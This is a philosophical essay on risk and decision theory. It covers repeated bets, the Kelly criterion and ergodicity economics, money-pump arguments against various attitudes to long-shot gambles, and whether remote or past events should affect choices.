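In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson questioned whether repeating a bet many times makes it any more acceptable. He had offered some colleagues a coin toss on which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. Over 100 bets, the average gain is $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is about one in 2,300.

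Samuelson proved that this colleague was inconsistent if he maximised expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Suppose he has made 99 bets and may decline the last. He would decline it, whatever he had won or lost so far. That makes the 99th bet the last one to consider, so he would decline that too, and so on back to the first. Having to make all 100 bets can't be better for him than being free to stop. (Samuelson warned that the theorem doesn't cover someone who would accept the single bet once he was richer.)

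Samuelson said his colleague should have asked for 100 bets, each a hundredth the size. The colleague could then lose at most $100 in total and would very probably gain about $50. Insurers likewise make each owner safer by dividing the risk among more owners, not by insuring more ships. The devil does not offer anything comparable, such as a hundred tickets that each risk a hundredth of a life.

### Combining many decisions

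Samuelson's theorem does not apply to someone who rejects the independence axiom and with it expected utility. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong tries to show that even such a person should follow expected utility in most situations. He takes her utility function as given and assumes that she values a gamble at almost its average if its standard deviation is small enough compared with that average. He also assumes that she never values a gamble above its average just because it is risky.

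1. Suppose she will face n independent gambles, each with an average utility of β and a standard deviation below K.
2. If she accepts them all, the total has an average of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. As a share of the average, the standard deviation is below K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.
3. For a large enough n, she therefore values the whole package at almost nβ.
4. If she refused more than a small share ε of the gambles, her average would fall below (1 − ε)nβ, and she would value what was left at no more than that. So she should accept nearly all of them.

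For example, if a woman values gambles at their average utility minus one standard deviation, she refuses a free 10% chance of a benefit with utility U. But she accepts a package of ten such chances, independent and for separate benefits, because the package has an average of U and a standard deviation of 0.95 × U.

Armstrong's exception for extreme choices applies only while they are rare. He wrote that someone would have to use expected utility if they expected to meet Pascal's mugger 3^^^3 times, but not otherwise. His example was the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI. He estimated that the value of its budget grew much faster than the budget itself, so that expected utility would favor spending all its income on lottery tickets. He would still have been very disappointed if it had done so. One commenter doubted that the charity's returns increased in this way.

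The exception arises because the theorem requires the limit K. Even if a woman makes a million ordinary decisions in her life, the spread of the devil's last ticket is so large that her total remains almost as uncertain as the ticket alone. She also cannot add the devil's tickets together, because each replaces the one before. Her attitude to a gamble then depends, awkwardly, on how many similar gambles she expects to meet. Armstrong accepted this and wanted his rule to merge gradually into expected utility as extreme choices became more common.

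### When the average and the typical result separate

Repetition makes the average a better guide when results add up, but it can make the average a worse guide when they multiply. The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) illustrate this with a fair coin in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. A player starts with $1, and each toss raises her wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The average gain is 5% per toss, so her mean wealth after 100 tosses is 1.05^100, or about $131.

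But a head multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a tail by 0.6, so one of each multiplies it by 0.9. The median player throws 50 of each in 100 rounds and turns a dollar into 0.9^50 dollars, about half a cent. Only 14% of players finish ahead. More than half of the mean final wealth comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who throws at least 71 heads, so 100 rounds of a modest bet amount to something like a long shot.

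The mean and median differ because each toss multiplies the player's wealth. If she instead won 50 cents or lost 40 cents on every toss, whatever her wealth, both would be $6 after 100 tosses.

Logarithms turn the multiplication back into addition. If each round multiplies wealth by a factor r, then

ln(final wealth/initial wealth) = ln r1 + ln r2 + … + ln rn.

The law of large numbers applies to this sum, so over a long series the growth per round approaches the expected value of ln r. For the coin, this is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.053, a loss of about 5% per toss. Now let the player stake only a share f of her wealth each time. Her growth rate is

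g(f) = ½ × ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ × ln(1 − 0.4f).

It is highest where 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 1/4.

| Share staked on each toss | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| All | $131.50 | $0.005 |
| Half | $11.81 | $1.00 |
| A quarter | $3.46 | $1.86 |
| Nothing | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The *Kelly rule* is to choose the stake with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. It is named after J. L. Kelly, who showed in 1956 that it yields the fastest long-run growth. Ziemba's list of its merits in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) includes that it maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach a distant goal. One drawback is that it can require extremely large bets when the odds look very favourable.

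### Double or nothing with the Earth

The best-known recent discussion of such a gamble is in the economist Tyler Cowen's 2022 interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler). Bankman-Fried described himself as a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, and felt very strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society.

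Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical on the assumption that the two Earths would never interact, since humanity might otherwise have colonised the second one anyway. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

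| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 5.7 × 10^-30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |

His answer is correct about the average, which rises by 2% a round. But after 100 rounds the enormously valuable existence is far less likely than a win on the devil's last ticket. Bankman-Fried said elsewhere in the interview that this kind of mathematics works well as long as all the numbers are finite. But a plan to play for ever has infinitely many rounds, and it is certain to end with nothing.

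The game is the reverse of the bet Samuelson offered at lunch. One round will probably succeed, but playing two will probably destroy everything. Later wins can't make up for a loss, because a loss ends the game.

The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes its expected growth rate. For an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, staking a fraction f gives a growth rate of p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = 2p − 1. At 51%, a player should stake 2% of what she has. Staking everything gives a growth rate of minus infinity, because ln 0 is minus infinity. Cowen's game only lets a player stake everything or nothing, so someone who follows the rule refuses to play even once.

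### Samuelson's reply to the Kelly rule

If everyone had reason to maximise long-run growth, people could reject Cowen's game without appealing to anybody's attitude to risk. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, argued that not everyone has such a reason. Even over a long series of gambles, the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, does not come close to maximising expected utility for every utility function.

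Suppose one player stakes all their wealth on each of Peters and Gell-Mann's 100 tosses, and another stakes a quarter of theirs, as the Kelly criterion recommends. The Kelly player finishes ahead with a probability of about 96%. Someone who values every dollar equally should still stake everything, because that makes mean final wealth 38 times as high. A more cautious person, with utility −1/W for wealth W, should stake only about an eighth. Playing for longer makes the Kelly player more likely to be ahead, but it also increases the other player's advantage in mean wealth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson (2011) conceded that the Kelly player would beat him with odds approaching certainty, but said that he was acting on his own tastes for risk.

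He had already shown in the 1963 article that if you always choose the option that will probably leave you better off, you can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These three bets follow his pattern.

| Bet | Result with probability 51% | Result with probability 49% |
|---|---|---|
| X | Gain $1 | Lose $100 |
| Y | $0 | $0 |
| Z | Lose $1 | Gain $100 |

X will probably turn out better than Y, and Y better than Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z has a 74% chance of turning out better than X.

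*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* also shows that a favorable speculative investment may have to be repeated many times before it is likely to pay off, especially when risks are high. Someone who repeatedly stakes 2% of her wealth on even-money bets with a 51% chance of winning needs about 27,000 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who never bet.

Samuelson's reply refutes the claim that everyone must follow the Kelly rule, but it doesn't show that people should value every dollar, or every Earth, equally. A person with logarithmic utility has a good reason to follow the rule. That reason is her utility function, and she would have the same reason if she played only once.

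### The ergodicity dispute

Peters and Gell-Mann reject this way of putting it. A quantity is *ergodic*, in their sense, if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over a long time in a single case. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, but its growth rate is. They argue that an individual lives through time and has no access to parallel cases, so she should maximise the growth of her wealth over time. On their view, the logarithm comes from the way gains and losses multiply, not from her psychology. Where gains and losses add instead of multiplying, she should maximise the ordinary average. Peters and his collaborators call this approach *ergodicity economics*.

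They also think it answers Menger's argument for bounded utility, in which the prizes of a St Petersburg game grow so fast that the expected utility is infinite even if utility is logarithmic. They point out that someone with logarithmic utility would still never pay a price that could bankrupt her. But by their own calculation, if the number of possible tosses is unlimited, she would pay any price that leaves her with some money, however little. They reply that real sums of money are always finite, which is true but doesn't help with Omega's offers.

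*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), by Peters and Adamou, makes the stronger claim that people who maximise expected utility are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the way their wealth changes. This is not true in general. The cautious player who stakes an eighth of her wealth on each toss still grows richer, by about 0.5% a round compared with 0.6% under the Kelly rule.

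Economists have answered sharply. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, point out that expected utility theory applies to a single choice by one person, and its standard justifications mention neither repetition nor parallel universes. They also give a counterexample to the growth rule. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes:

- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with less than a cent.
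- Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. She has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million.

In powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 per round and B's is about −19, so the growth rule favors A, though almost everyone would choose B. Proponents could object that three rounds are too few, but Doctor and colleagues can construct a similar example for any finite number of rounds. The logarithm has no lower bound, so a tiny chance of near-total loss can determine the ranking, as it does here, even though the rule is meant to track the typical result.

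Experiments have tested whether people become more cautious when gains multiply, which is hard to reconcile with Toda's complaint in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) that ergodicity economics has produced few testable implications. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues had 18 people make over 600 choices each, in separate sessions where gains and losses either added or multiplied. Risk aversion rose in the multiplying sessions, in most cases to near the level that maximises growth. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, objected that participants were paid for ten randomly chosen rounds, with limits on the total, and that results are harder to foresee when they multiply. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues tested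 hypothetical choices and found a similar rise only among people who had to answer quickly.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, ran a larger test in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026) and registered its design in advance. Participants learned how each of nine images changed a balance of 1,000 points, then chose 160 times between two pairs of images. A coin toss decided which image in the chosen pair took effect. In one session the images added or subtracted up to about 440 points, and in the other they multiplied the balance by factors from 0.427 to 2.164. Real payments depended on the final balance and averaged about $75.

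The researchers measured risk aversion on a scale where 0 means maximising the average and 1 means maximising the logarithm. Ergodicity economics predicts 0 in the adding session and 1 in the multiplying one, while a fixed utility function, as they modelled it, predicts the same number in both. They recruited 68 people and excluded ten, eight of them for failing to learn the images well enough. Among the remaining 58, the evidence for the ergodicity model passed their threshold of a Bayes factor of 10, meaning the data were at least ten times as probable under that model as under the alternative.

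This is good evidence that people adapt to the way gains combine, but it doesn't refute expected utility. Someone with a fixed logarithmic utility for her final payment could behave in much the same way. In the adding session, if she expects to build up a balance much larger than any single stake, she has little reason to be cautious about each choice. The experiment also concerns how people actually choose, so it can't show how they should choose when no further choices will follow.

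### Games without an ordinary expected value

A different appeal to repetition concerns gambles that have no expected value, such as the Pasadena game, where the sum of the terms depends on their order. Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) proposes that the long-run average payout of repeated plays might still constrain what one play is worth. A game has a *strong expectation* if the average payout has probability 1 of converging to some value as play continues. It has a *weak expectation* if there is a value such that, for any margin of error, the probability that the average lies within that margin of the value approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. In a game with only a weak expectation, the average may still make large jumps, but they become rarer.

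The Pasadena game has no strong expectation, but its weak expectation is ln 2, or about 0.69. The St Petersburg game has no finite expectation of either kind. Its average payout per play keeps rising with the number of plays, to roughly 10 years after a thousand plays and 20 after a million.

In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Ordinary expectations raise the same doubt. The devil's last ticket has a strong expectation of 1.9 × 10^49,978 years, and anyone who could play it 10^24 times would get close to that average, but it is not obvious why this average should matter to someone who will play once.

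### One draw

Peters and Gell-Mann say they did not develop their methods for a bet after which the player drops dead, which is what happens to nearly everyone who takes the devil's last ticket. The growth rule also fails in Yudkowsky's version if early death counts as zero years, because a 20% chance of death already makes the expected logarithm minus infinity. The rule therefore gives all of Omega's offers the same score.

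A gamble that each person takes only once might still count as repeated if many people take it. If 10^22 people each took the last ticket, we should expect about two of them to win. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that averages matter to a large group whose members share their resources. Shipowners can share money in this way, but the two winners could not give any of their years to the people who died.

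The long run therefore provides no reason to take the last ticket, but this doesn't make taking it a mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to single choices, and so does the argument that small cuts in probability are worth accepting for large enough gains. The devil's first ticket, which gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, also involves only one draw, and hardly anyone would refuse it because of that. The same is true of every ticket in the series, so anyone who wants to stop between the first and the last needs a further reason.

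## Whether refusing a trade opens an agent to exploitation

Yudkowsky's victim pays Omega a penny for the first trade, makes about 2.3 billion more trades for free, and then pays another penny to get her original gamble back. Omega could then start again and take two more cents. This is a *money pump*, a series of offers that leaves a person who accepts them all certainly worse off than if she had refused them all. If stopping partway through the trades always left people open to a money pump, that would be a reason to accept every trade.

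### Why the victim pays twice

The victim loses her two cents because she prefers each ticket to the one before it and also prefers the first ticket to the last. A woman who values every year equally pays the opening penny and takes every trade, but she declines to go back because she thinks the last ticket is far better than the first. A woman with the bounded scale L/(L + 100) refuses the first trade and pays nothing. The LessWrong reader who meant to stop at 79% pays the opening penny, gets a longer life for it, and has no reason to buy back a ticket he likes less.

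So circular preferences, not a refusal to trade, expose the victim to exploitation. According to the LessWrong post *Money pumping*, people with complete and continuous preferences can go round such a circle at a loss only if their preferences are intransitive.

The victim may not be irrational. She hears the offers one at a time, and she may change her mind when she sees where they have led. Gustafsson (2022) accepts only money pumps in which the person knows the whole series in advance, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more (*Money-Pump Arguments*).

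Suppose Omega announces every offer at the start, including the offer to go back, and that refusing any offer ends the series. The victim follows the ten-point rule, which tells her to take the longer life unless the chances differ by at least ten percentage points. She foresees that if her chance falls to 70% or less, she will carry on to the end and buy back her first ticket. She prefers any ticket with a chance above 70% to that result, so she stops at the last of them, after 133,531 trades, and planning ahead saves her the second penny.

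### A pump that works on people who look ahead

Foresight doesn't always protect someone with circular preferences from exploitation. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) discusses pumps that work on people who reason backwards from the last offer. The devil can build such a pump from three of his tickets: the sure year, the 60th ticket (a 94.2% chance of 10^60 years) and the 120th (an 88.7% chance of 10^120 years). Under the ten-point rule, a woman prefers the 60th to the sure year, the 120th to the 60th, and the sure year to the 120th.

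She holds the sure year, and the devil announces three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

1. Pay a penny and keep the sure year.
2. Swap the sure year for the 120th ticket.
3. Swap the sure year for the 60th ticket.

If she reaches the last offer, she will accept it. The second offer is therefore a choice between the 120th ticket and the 60th, and she will take the 120th. That makes the first offer a choice between the 120th ticket and the sure year less a penny, so she pays the penny. She could have kept the sure year without paying by refusing all three offers.

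Critics of earlier money pumps objected that backward reasoning requires a person to trust that she will choose rationally in the future, even after she has chosen irrationally. That objection fails here because the choice she makes at each stage ends the series.

A person with gaps in her preferences is in a better position. Suppose she cannot rank the devil's tenth ticket against his 700th, and still cannot if one happy day is taken off either. She might swap the tenth for the 700th, then swap that for the tenth less a day. But her preferences don't require either swap, and she can avoid the loss by keeping to any plan she doesn't prefer to abandon. Gustafsson replies that if she has no preference for keeping to the plan, it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational. That may be so, but it doesn't show that her preferences force her to lose a day.

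### A pump for independence

Few of the proposals for stopping the trades involve circular preferences. Many more violate independence, and there is a money pump for those violations too. Suppose a woman ranks tickets by their median outcome, and her ticket gives her just over a 50% chance of living L years. If she were sure of L years, she would swap them for a 99.9999% chance of some longer life of M years. She refuses the same swap now because it would leave her with less than a 50% chance of M years. Omega says it will offer the swap after the draw unless she pays a penny to prevent it.

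```
Pay Omega a penny to stay away?
├── Yes: just over a 50% chance of L years, less a penny
└── No: the draw takes place
    ├── The ticket loses: early death
    └── The ticket wins: swap L years for a 99.9999% chance of M?
        ├── No: L years
        └── Yes: almost certainly M years, otherwise early death
```

The agent knows that if her ticket wins, she will accept the swap. Refusing to pay would therefore give her slightly less than a 50% chance of a long life, so the median outcome would be early death, and she pays the penny. But if she had kept the penny and then turned down the swap, she would have been a penny better off whatever the result of the draw.

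Gustafsson shows that if someone's preference between two options reverses when she has only a chance of getting each, she will pay to avoid a choice that she could have made for free.

Kosonen uses this pump against people who discount small probabilities. Suppose a lottery pays $1 with probability 98%. Otherwise, the player can either walk away with nothing or toss a fair coin, on which she wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. She is a tail discounter who ignores 1% of the probability at each end of the range of outcomes. Before the lottery, someone offers, for a penny, to remove her option of walking away.

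| Plan | 98% | 1% | 1% | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the penny | $0.99 | $0.99 | −$1,000,000.01 | $0.99 |
| Pay nothing, then toss | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 | $1 |
| Pay nothing, then walk away | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0.9898 |

Before the lottery, the million-dollar loss has a 1% chance and falls wholly in the tail that she ignores, so she prefers the plan of tossing. But if she later has to choose between tossing and walking away, the loss will have a 50% chance, and she will walk away. She foresees this and pays the penny to remove the option of walking away. As Kosonen points out, she would do so however large the possible loss was.

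A rule that measures gains and losses relative to what the player already has can avoid this version of the problem, because she counts walking away as an improvement on the gamble she holds. Kosonen replies that the problem returns if someone offers her the gamble before she holds it.

Buchak's theory is open to a similar money pump because it permits the Allais preferences. An agent with these preferences prefers a sure $1 million to gamble A (an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million), but prefers gamble C (a 10% chance of $5 million) to gamble D (an 11% chance of $1 million). Suppose a coin toss will give her A or D, and afterwards she may pay two cents to swap A for the sure million or D for C. She would pay in either case. But before the toss, her overall chances are 50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing, with or without the swaps. Because the swaps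 would cost her two cents without improving these chances, she will pay one cent in advance to prevent them, although she could refuse them for free after the toss.

If this woman values every year equally, she accepts all of Omega's trades. Vulnerability to a money pump therefore has little to do with being too cautious about long shots.

### Sticking to a plan

The most popular reply, known as *resolute choice*, is that a sensible person makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. The woman who follows the median rule could resolve to turn down the swap if her ticket wins, and then she would have no reason to pay Omega. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money pumps.

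In the simplest version, she turns down the swap even though she would prefer to accept it when the time comes. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to act against what one prefers, all things considered. She made the plan because she might lose the draw, but by then she has won it. She could instead change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer wants the swap. Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument, since it was directed against her original preferences. She could also make herself unable to accept, but the decision tree doesn't include that option, and if Omega added it, Omega could charge for it.

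She might also value keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs, because what she intended beforehand makes no difference to her future once the draw is over.

This criticism of the woman who has won L years is too quick. She would still have an extremely long life if she kept her resolution, and many people think there is some reason not to reopen a decision whenever it becomes tempting to do so. This defense is much weaker for Kosonen's tail discounter. To carry out the plan she ranks highest, she has to risk losing a million dollars on a coin toss when she could walk away. Kosonen adds that one can change the numbers so that the loss is almost certain once the choice arrives. No resolution could make it reasonable to go ahead with the plan in that case.

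Kosonen thinks the agent's preferences are wrong even if she keeps every resolution. If she could decide about the coin in advance, she would commit to tossing it rather than wait to learn whether the lottery had paid her $1. She would turn down free, relevant information to keep a terrible gamble. A defender could answer that this only restates the complaint about her original preference, but it does at least show that the complaint doesn't depend on anyone taking her money.

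### Foresight, and the absence of exploiters

Foresight saved the victim in Yudkowsky's story, but it makes matters worse in the money pump for independence. Someone who predicts that she will accept the later swap pays a penny to prevent it. Someone who doesn't think ahead keeps her penny and accepts the swap. She ends up with a gamble that she ranked lower at the start, but not with a certain loss.

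One can also object that there are no exploiters like Omega, and that preferences that would cause trouble only in an invented situation are harmless. To rule this out, Gustafsson's argument needs the premise that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, it is irrational to have those preferences in any situation. On this view, the pump reveals a conflict that already existed, much as a calculation can reveal that two beliefs are inconsistent before anyone has acted on them.

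This premise is open to doubt, because a habit that serves someone well in every choice she will ever face might be reasonable even if a demon could punish it. But this doubt is awkward to raise in a discussion of the lifespan dilemma. Someone who changes her decision rule because the devil might offer her 50,000 trades has little ground to object that the exploiter in a money pump is far-fetched.

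### McGee's endless bets

Expected utility maximisers are safe from these finite money pumps, even if their utility is unbounded and they accept every trade. But infinite pumps are a problem for agents with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a series of bets due to Vann McGee. A stranger will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and the player values every dollar equally.

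| Bet | Wins | Loses | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $4 if it is on toss 1 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $22 if it is on toss 3 | $0.0625 |

The series continues this way forever. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so the player takes them all. The expected gains add up to $2, but she is certain to lose $1. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, she wins $21 on the third bet and loses $22 on the fourth.

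The series resembles a lifespan dilemma that never ends. After 20 bets, the player has about one chance in a million of being $3,145,725 ahead, but she has almost certainly lost a dollar. Each further bet halves her chance of winning and slightly more than doubles the prize. Her loss becomes certain only after infinitely many bets, because she still has some chance of winning after any finite number.

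*Trust in Bayes*, another LessWrong post, points out that McGee's argument doesn't require utility to be proportional to anything, or any outcome to be infinitely good. It requires only that utility have no upper limit, so that there is always a prize large enough for the next bet. A commenter on the post adds that if utility is bounded, the expected value of the whole series equals the sum of the expected values of its bets, so bets that each look worth taking are also worth taking together.

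People with unbounded utility can reply that an infinite series of offers causes problems for everyone. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Donald Trump in Purgatory, where God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Each evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Trump always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

Gustafsson describes a case that traps even people with bounded utility. Suppose Omega keeps offering a woman one more happy day for free, and she may stop whenever she likes. But if she never stops, she must give back all the extra days and pay a penny. On any scale where longer lives are better, each offer is an improvement, yet accepting them all leaves her a penny worse off than when she began.

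Gustafsson argues that foresight protects her. Suppose that rationality required her to accept every offer. She could then predict that accepting the first one would lead her to lose a penny, so rationality would require her to refuse it, which contradicts the supposition. She still has to forgo some benefit, because wherever she stops, she could have had another day. Gustafsson concludes that paying for something one could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality, but missing a sure gain is not. According to Gustafsson, Arntzenius and colleagues think instead that if she can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices, rationality requires her to accept every offer and take the loss.

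Whoever is right, the case weakens McGee's argument. If endless offers can ruin someone whose preferences nobody would criticise, a loss from endless bets is poor evidence against unbounded utility.

### The St Petersburg exchange

A person with unbounded utility can also lose money in two trades, if the gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes. In one of Arntzenius and colleagues' examples, Bill Gates holds a lottery ticket worth some power of two in dollars. A second ticket is worth twice as much as the first with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that it is worth $2 if the first is worth $1. Whatever the first ticket is worth, the second is worth at least a seventh more on average, so Gates pays a cent to swap. But whatever the second ticket is worth, the first is also worth at least a seventh more on average, so he pays another cent to swap back. Like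 Yudkowsky's victim, he ends up with his original ticket and two cents less.

Gates can easily avoid exploitation. The two tickets give the same chances of the same prizes, so he could regard them as equally good and refuse to pay for either swap. Russell and Isaacs describe an exchange in which this response is unavailable because the player learns what she has won.

Suppose a woman who values every year equally holds a St Petersburg ticket that pays in happy years. Someone will tell her what the ticket has won, then offer her a fresh ticket for the same game in exchange for her winnings and two happy days. Her winnings are always finite, and she values the game above any finite number of years, so she will always accept. Even if she has won a trillion years, she will give them up for a ticket that will probably win only a few.

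Before she learns the result, she can foresee that she will end up with a fresh ticket minus two days, which is worse than the ticket she has. If the other person offers to leave in exchange for one day, she will accept to avoid hearing the result. She could have kept that day by listening and then refusing the swap.

This is the pump for independence with infinitely many branches after the draw instead of two. It involves only two decisions, so an endless series of offers cannot explain her loss, but it does need infinitely many outcomes. If the game paid nothing after 40 tosses, she would value it at 40 years. She would then swap a prize of 32 years or less and keep one of 64 years or more, so the information would be worth having.

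A defender of unbounded utility can again set aside gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson's defence of expected utility does so, and he notes that extending it to them requires an additional principle. But Omega could offer a St Petersburg gamble as easily as a lifespan written as a tower of exponents, so anyone who uses a money pump to criticise tail discounting but dismisses the pump against unbounded utility has to explain why the number of outcomes matters.

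The best explanation is probably that the game has no ordinary expected value, so a person may decline to rank it above every prize it could give. She would then have no reason to give up her trillion years. But the game gives at least as much as its shorter versions, some of which are worth more than a trillion years to her. If she leaves the game unranked, she must sometimes decline to prefer a gamble that could never turn out worse than the alternative.

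### What a sure loss is evidence of

Expected utility with a limit on utility is the only complete ranking considered here that escapes both the finite pumps and the St Petersburg exchange. Unbounded expected utility escapes only the finite pumps, while the median rule, tail discounting, Buchak's theory and circular preferences don't escape even those. Escaping both is a real advantage of a limit, though it would count for less with someone who finds the limit itself unbelievable. But Arntzenius and colleagues think that losses in the infinite cases don't count against a person's preferences, and that reasonable utility functions may well be unbounded.

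A money pump also can't show which preference a person should give up. The woman who pays Omega to stay away could remove the conflict by accepting the swap both before and after the draw, or by refusing it both times. If she always accepts, Omega can lead her down to one chance in 10^1000. If she always refuses, her reason has to be that M years are hardly better than L.

It is also strange to apply this test to the dilemma, because the test counts only certain losses. Gustafsson proposes a stricter standard, under which it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a given prize. That rules out an obsession with endless life, though he allows that an infinitely strong preference might justify the payment. It doesn't rule out recklessness about finite lives, since a reckless person can still hold that, for any given lifespan, some chance is too small to be worth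 a penny. Omega can keep such a person trading by lengthening the life each time it lowers the chance. Someone who takes all 2.3 billion trades passes every finite test even though she will almost certainly be dead within the hour, while someone who changes her mind at the end and buys back her first ticket fails, despite having an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years.

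## Whether events outside the agent's influence should change the choice

A woman choosing among the devil's tickets has only her own life to consider. A donor who can save or create other lives affects only a small share of all lives, because most people who ever live are out of reach. It seems obvious that the donor can ignore those people when deciding, but timid theories often don't allow this, which may be the most serious objection to them.

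### A galaxy out of reach

The problem is clearest if value has a limit. If distant galaxies once contained enormous numbers of good lives, the world may already be close to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, and they argue that every timid theory has some version of the problem.

Suppose a donor's utility for a world with n happy lives is n/(n + 1,000). A remote galaxy that she can't influence has a 50% chance of containing ten billion happy lives and a 50% chance of being empty. She can fund project B or project C, both of which would create lives nearby.

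| | Probability 50% | Probability 0.00005% | Probability 49.99995% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the remote galaxy | 10 billion | None | None |
| Lives that B adds | None | 10 billion | None |
| Lives that C adds | 10^16 | None | None |

C has a million times B's chance of success and would create a million times as many lives, yet the donor prefers B. B adds about 5 × 10^-7 to her expected utility because it would turn an empty world into one with a utility of almost 1. C adds only about 5 × 10^-8 because it would add lives to a world that already has a utility of 0.9999999. If the galaxy were certain to be empty and the projects kept their current chances of success, C would be about a million times as good as B.

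Someone who values every life equally but ignores the best 1% of outcomes has a similar problem. Suppose the galaxy has just under a 1% chance of containing ten billion lives. B could raise the chance of a world with ten billion lives to just over 1%, so that they begin to count, while all the lives C adds would fall in the 1% she ignores. More generally, a timid theory must at some point refuse to exchange a payoff for a slightly less probable one, however large. If the original payoff is in a remote galaxy, that refusal becomes a preference like the donor's.

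An agent could avoid the problem by considering only the difference her own choice makes. Barrett's rule does this, but someone who follows it can make a million apparent improvements and end up with a certain loss. Some concern with distant places also seems reasonable. In Tarsney's starship example, people prefer the design that works if humanity is alone, because they want intelligent life to survive somewhere. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest effects of this kind might be acceptable, but they object to the size of the effect when a donor prefers B to C.

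### Ancient history

Wilkinson argues that people who reject recklessness must let remote events affect their choices. The argument is most vivid when those events lie in the distant past. Derek Parfit had objected similarly to judging populations by their average well-being, because whether to have a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Suppose a donor counts every happy life in history, and a world with T billion of them has a utility of T/(T + 10). The donor can either add one billion happy lives for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 20 billion. The gamble is better only if history already contains more than eight billion happy lives. If archaeologists raised their estimate from seven billion to nine, the donor should switch to the gamble, although neither option has changed. A conscientious donor might have to pay for excavations before choosing.

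### Reckless theories with the same problem

Many reckless theories have the same problem, which weakens the case these examples seem to make for recklessness. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the number of lives in the world. This has no upper limit, so she is reckless. If nobody else exists, she prefers saving 100 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 300, because the expected utilities are 10 and 8.66. If a million other people exist in a place she can't reach, the certain option adds 0.050 to her expected utility and the gamble adds 0.075, so she prefers the gamble.

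In finite cases, only a utility proportional to the number of lives completely prevents events outside the agent's influence from changing the choice. Those events then add the same amount to the expected value of every option. But even this theory has problems when the number of distant lives has infinitely many possible values.

The remote-galaxy argument relies on a separability principle that things that are the same whatever one does should not affect which option is better. In a 2023 analysis of the arguments by Beckstead and Thomas and by Wilkinson, Jeffrey Russell showed that the general form of this principle is incompatible with recklessness.

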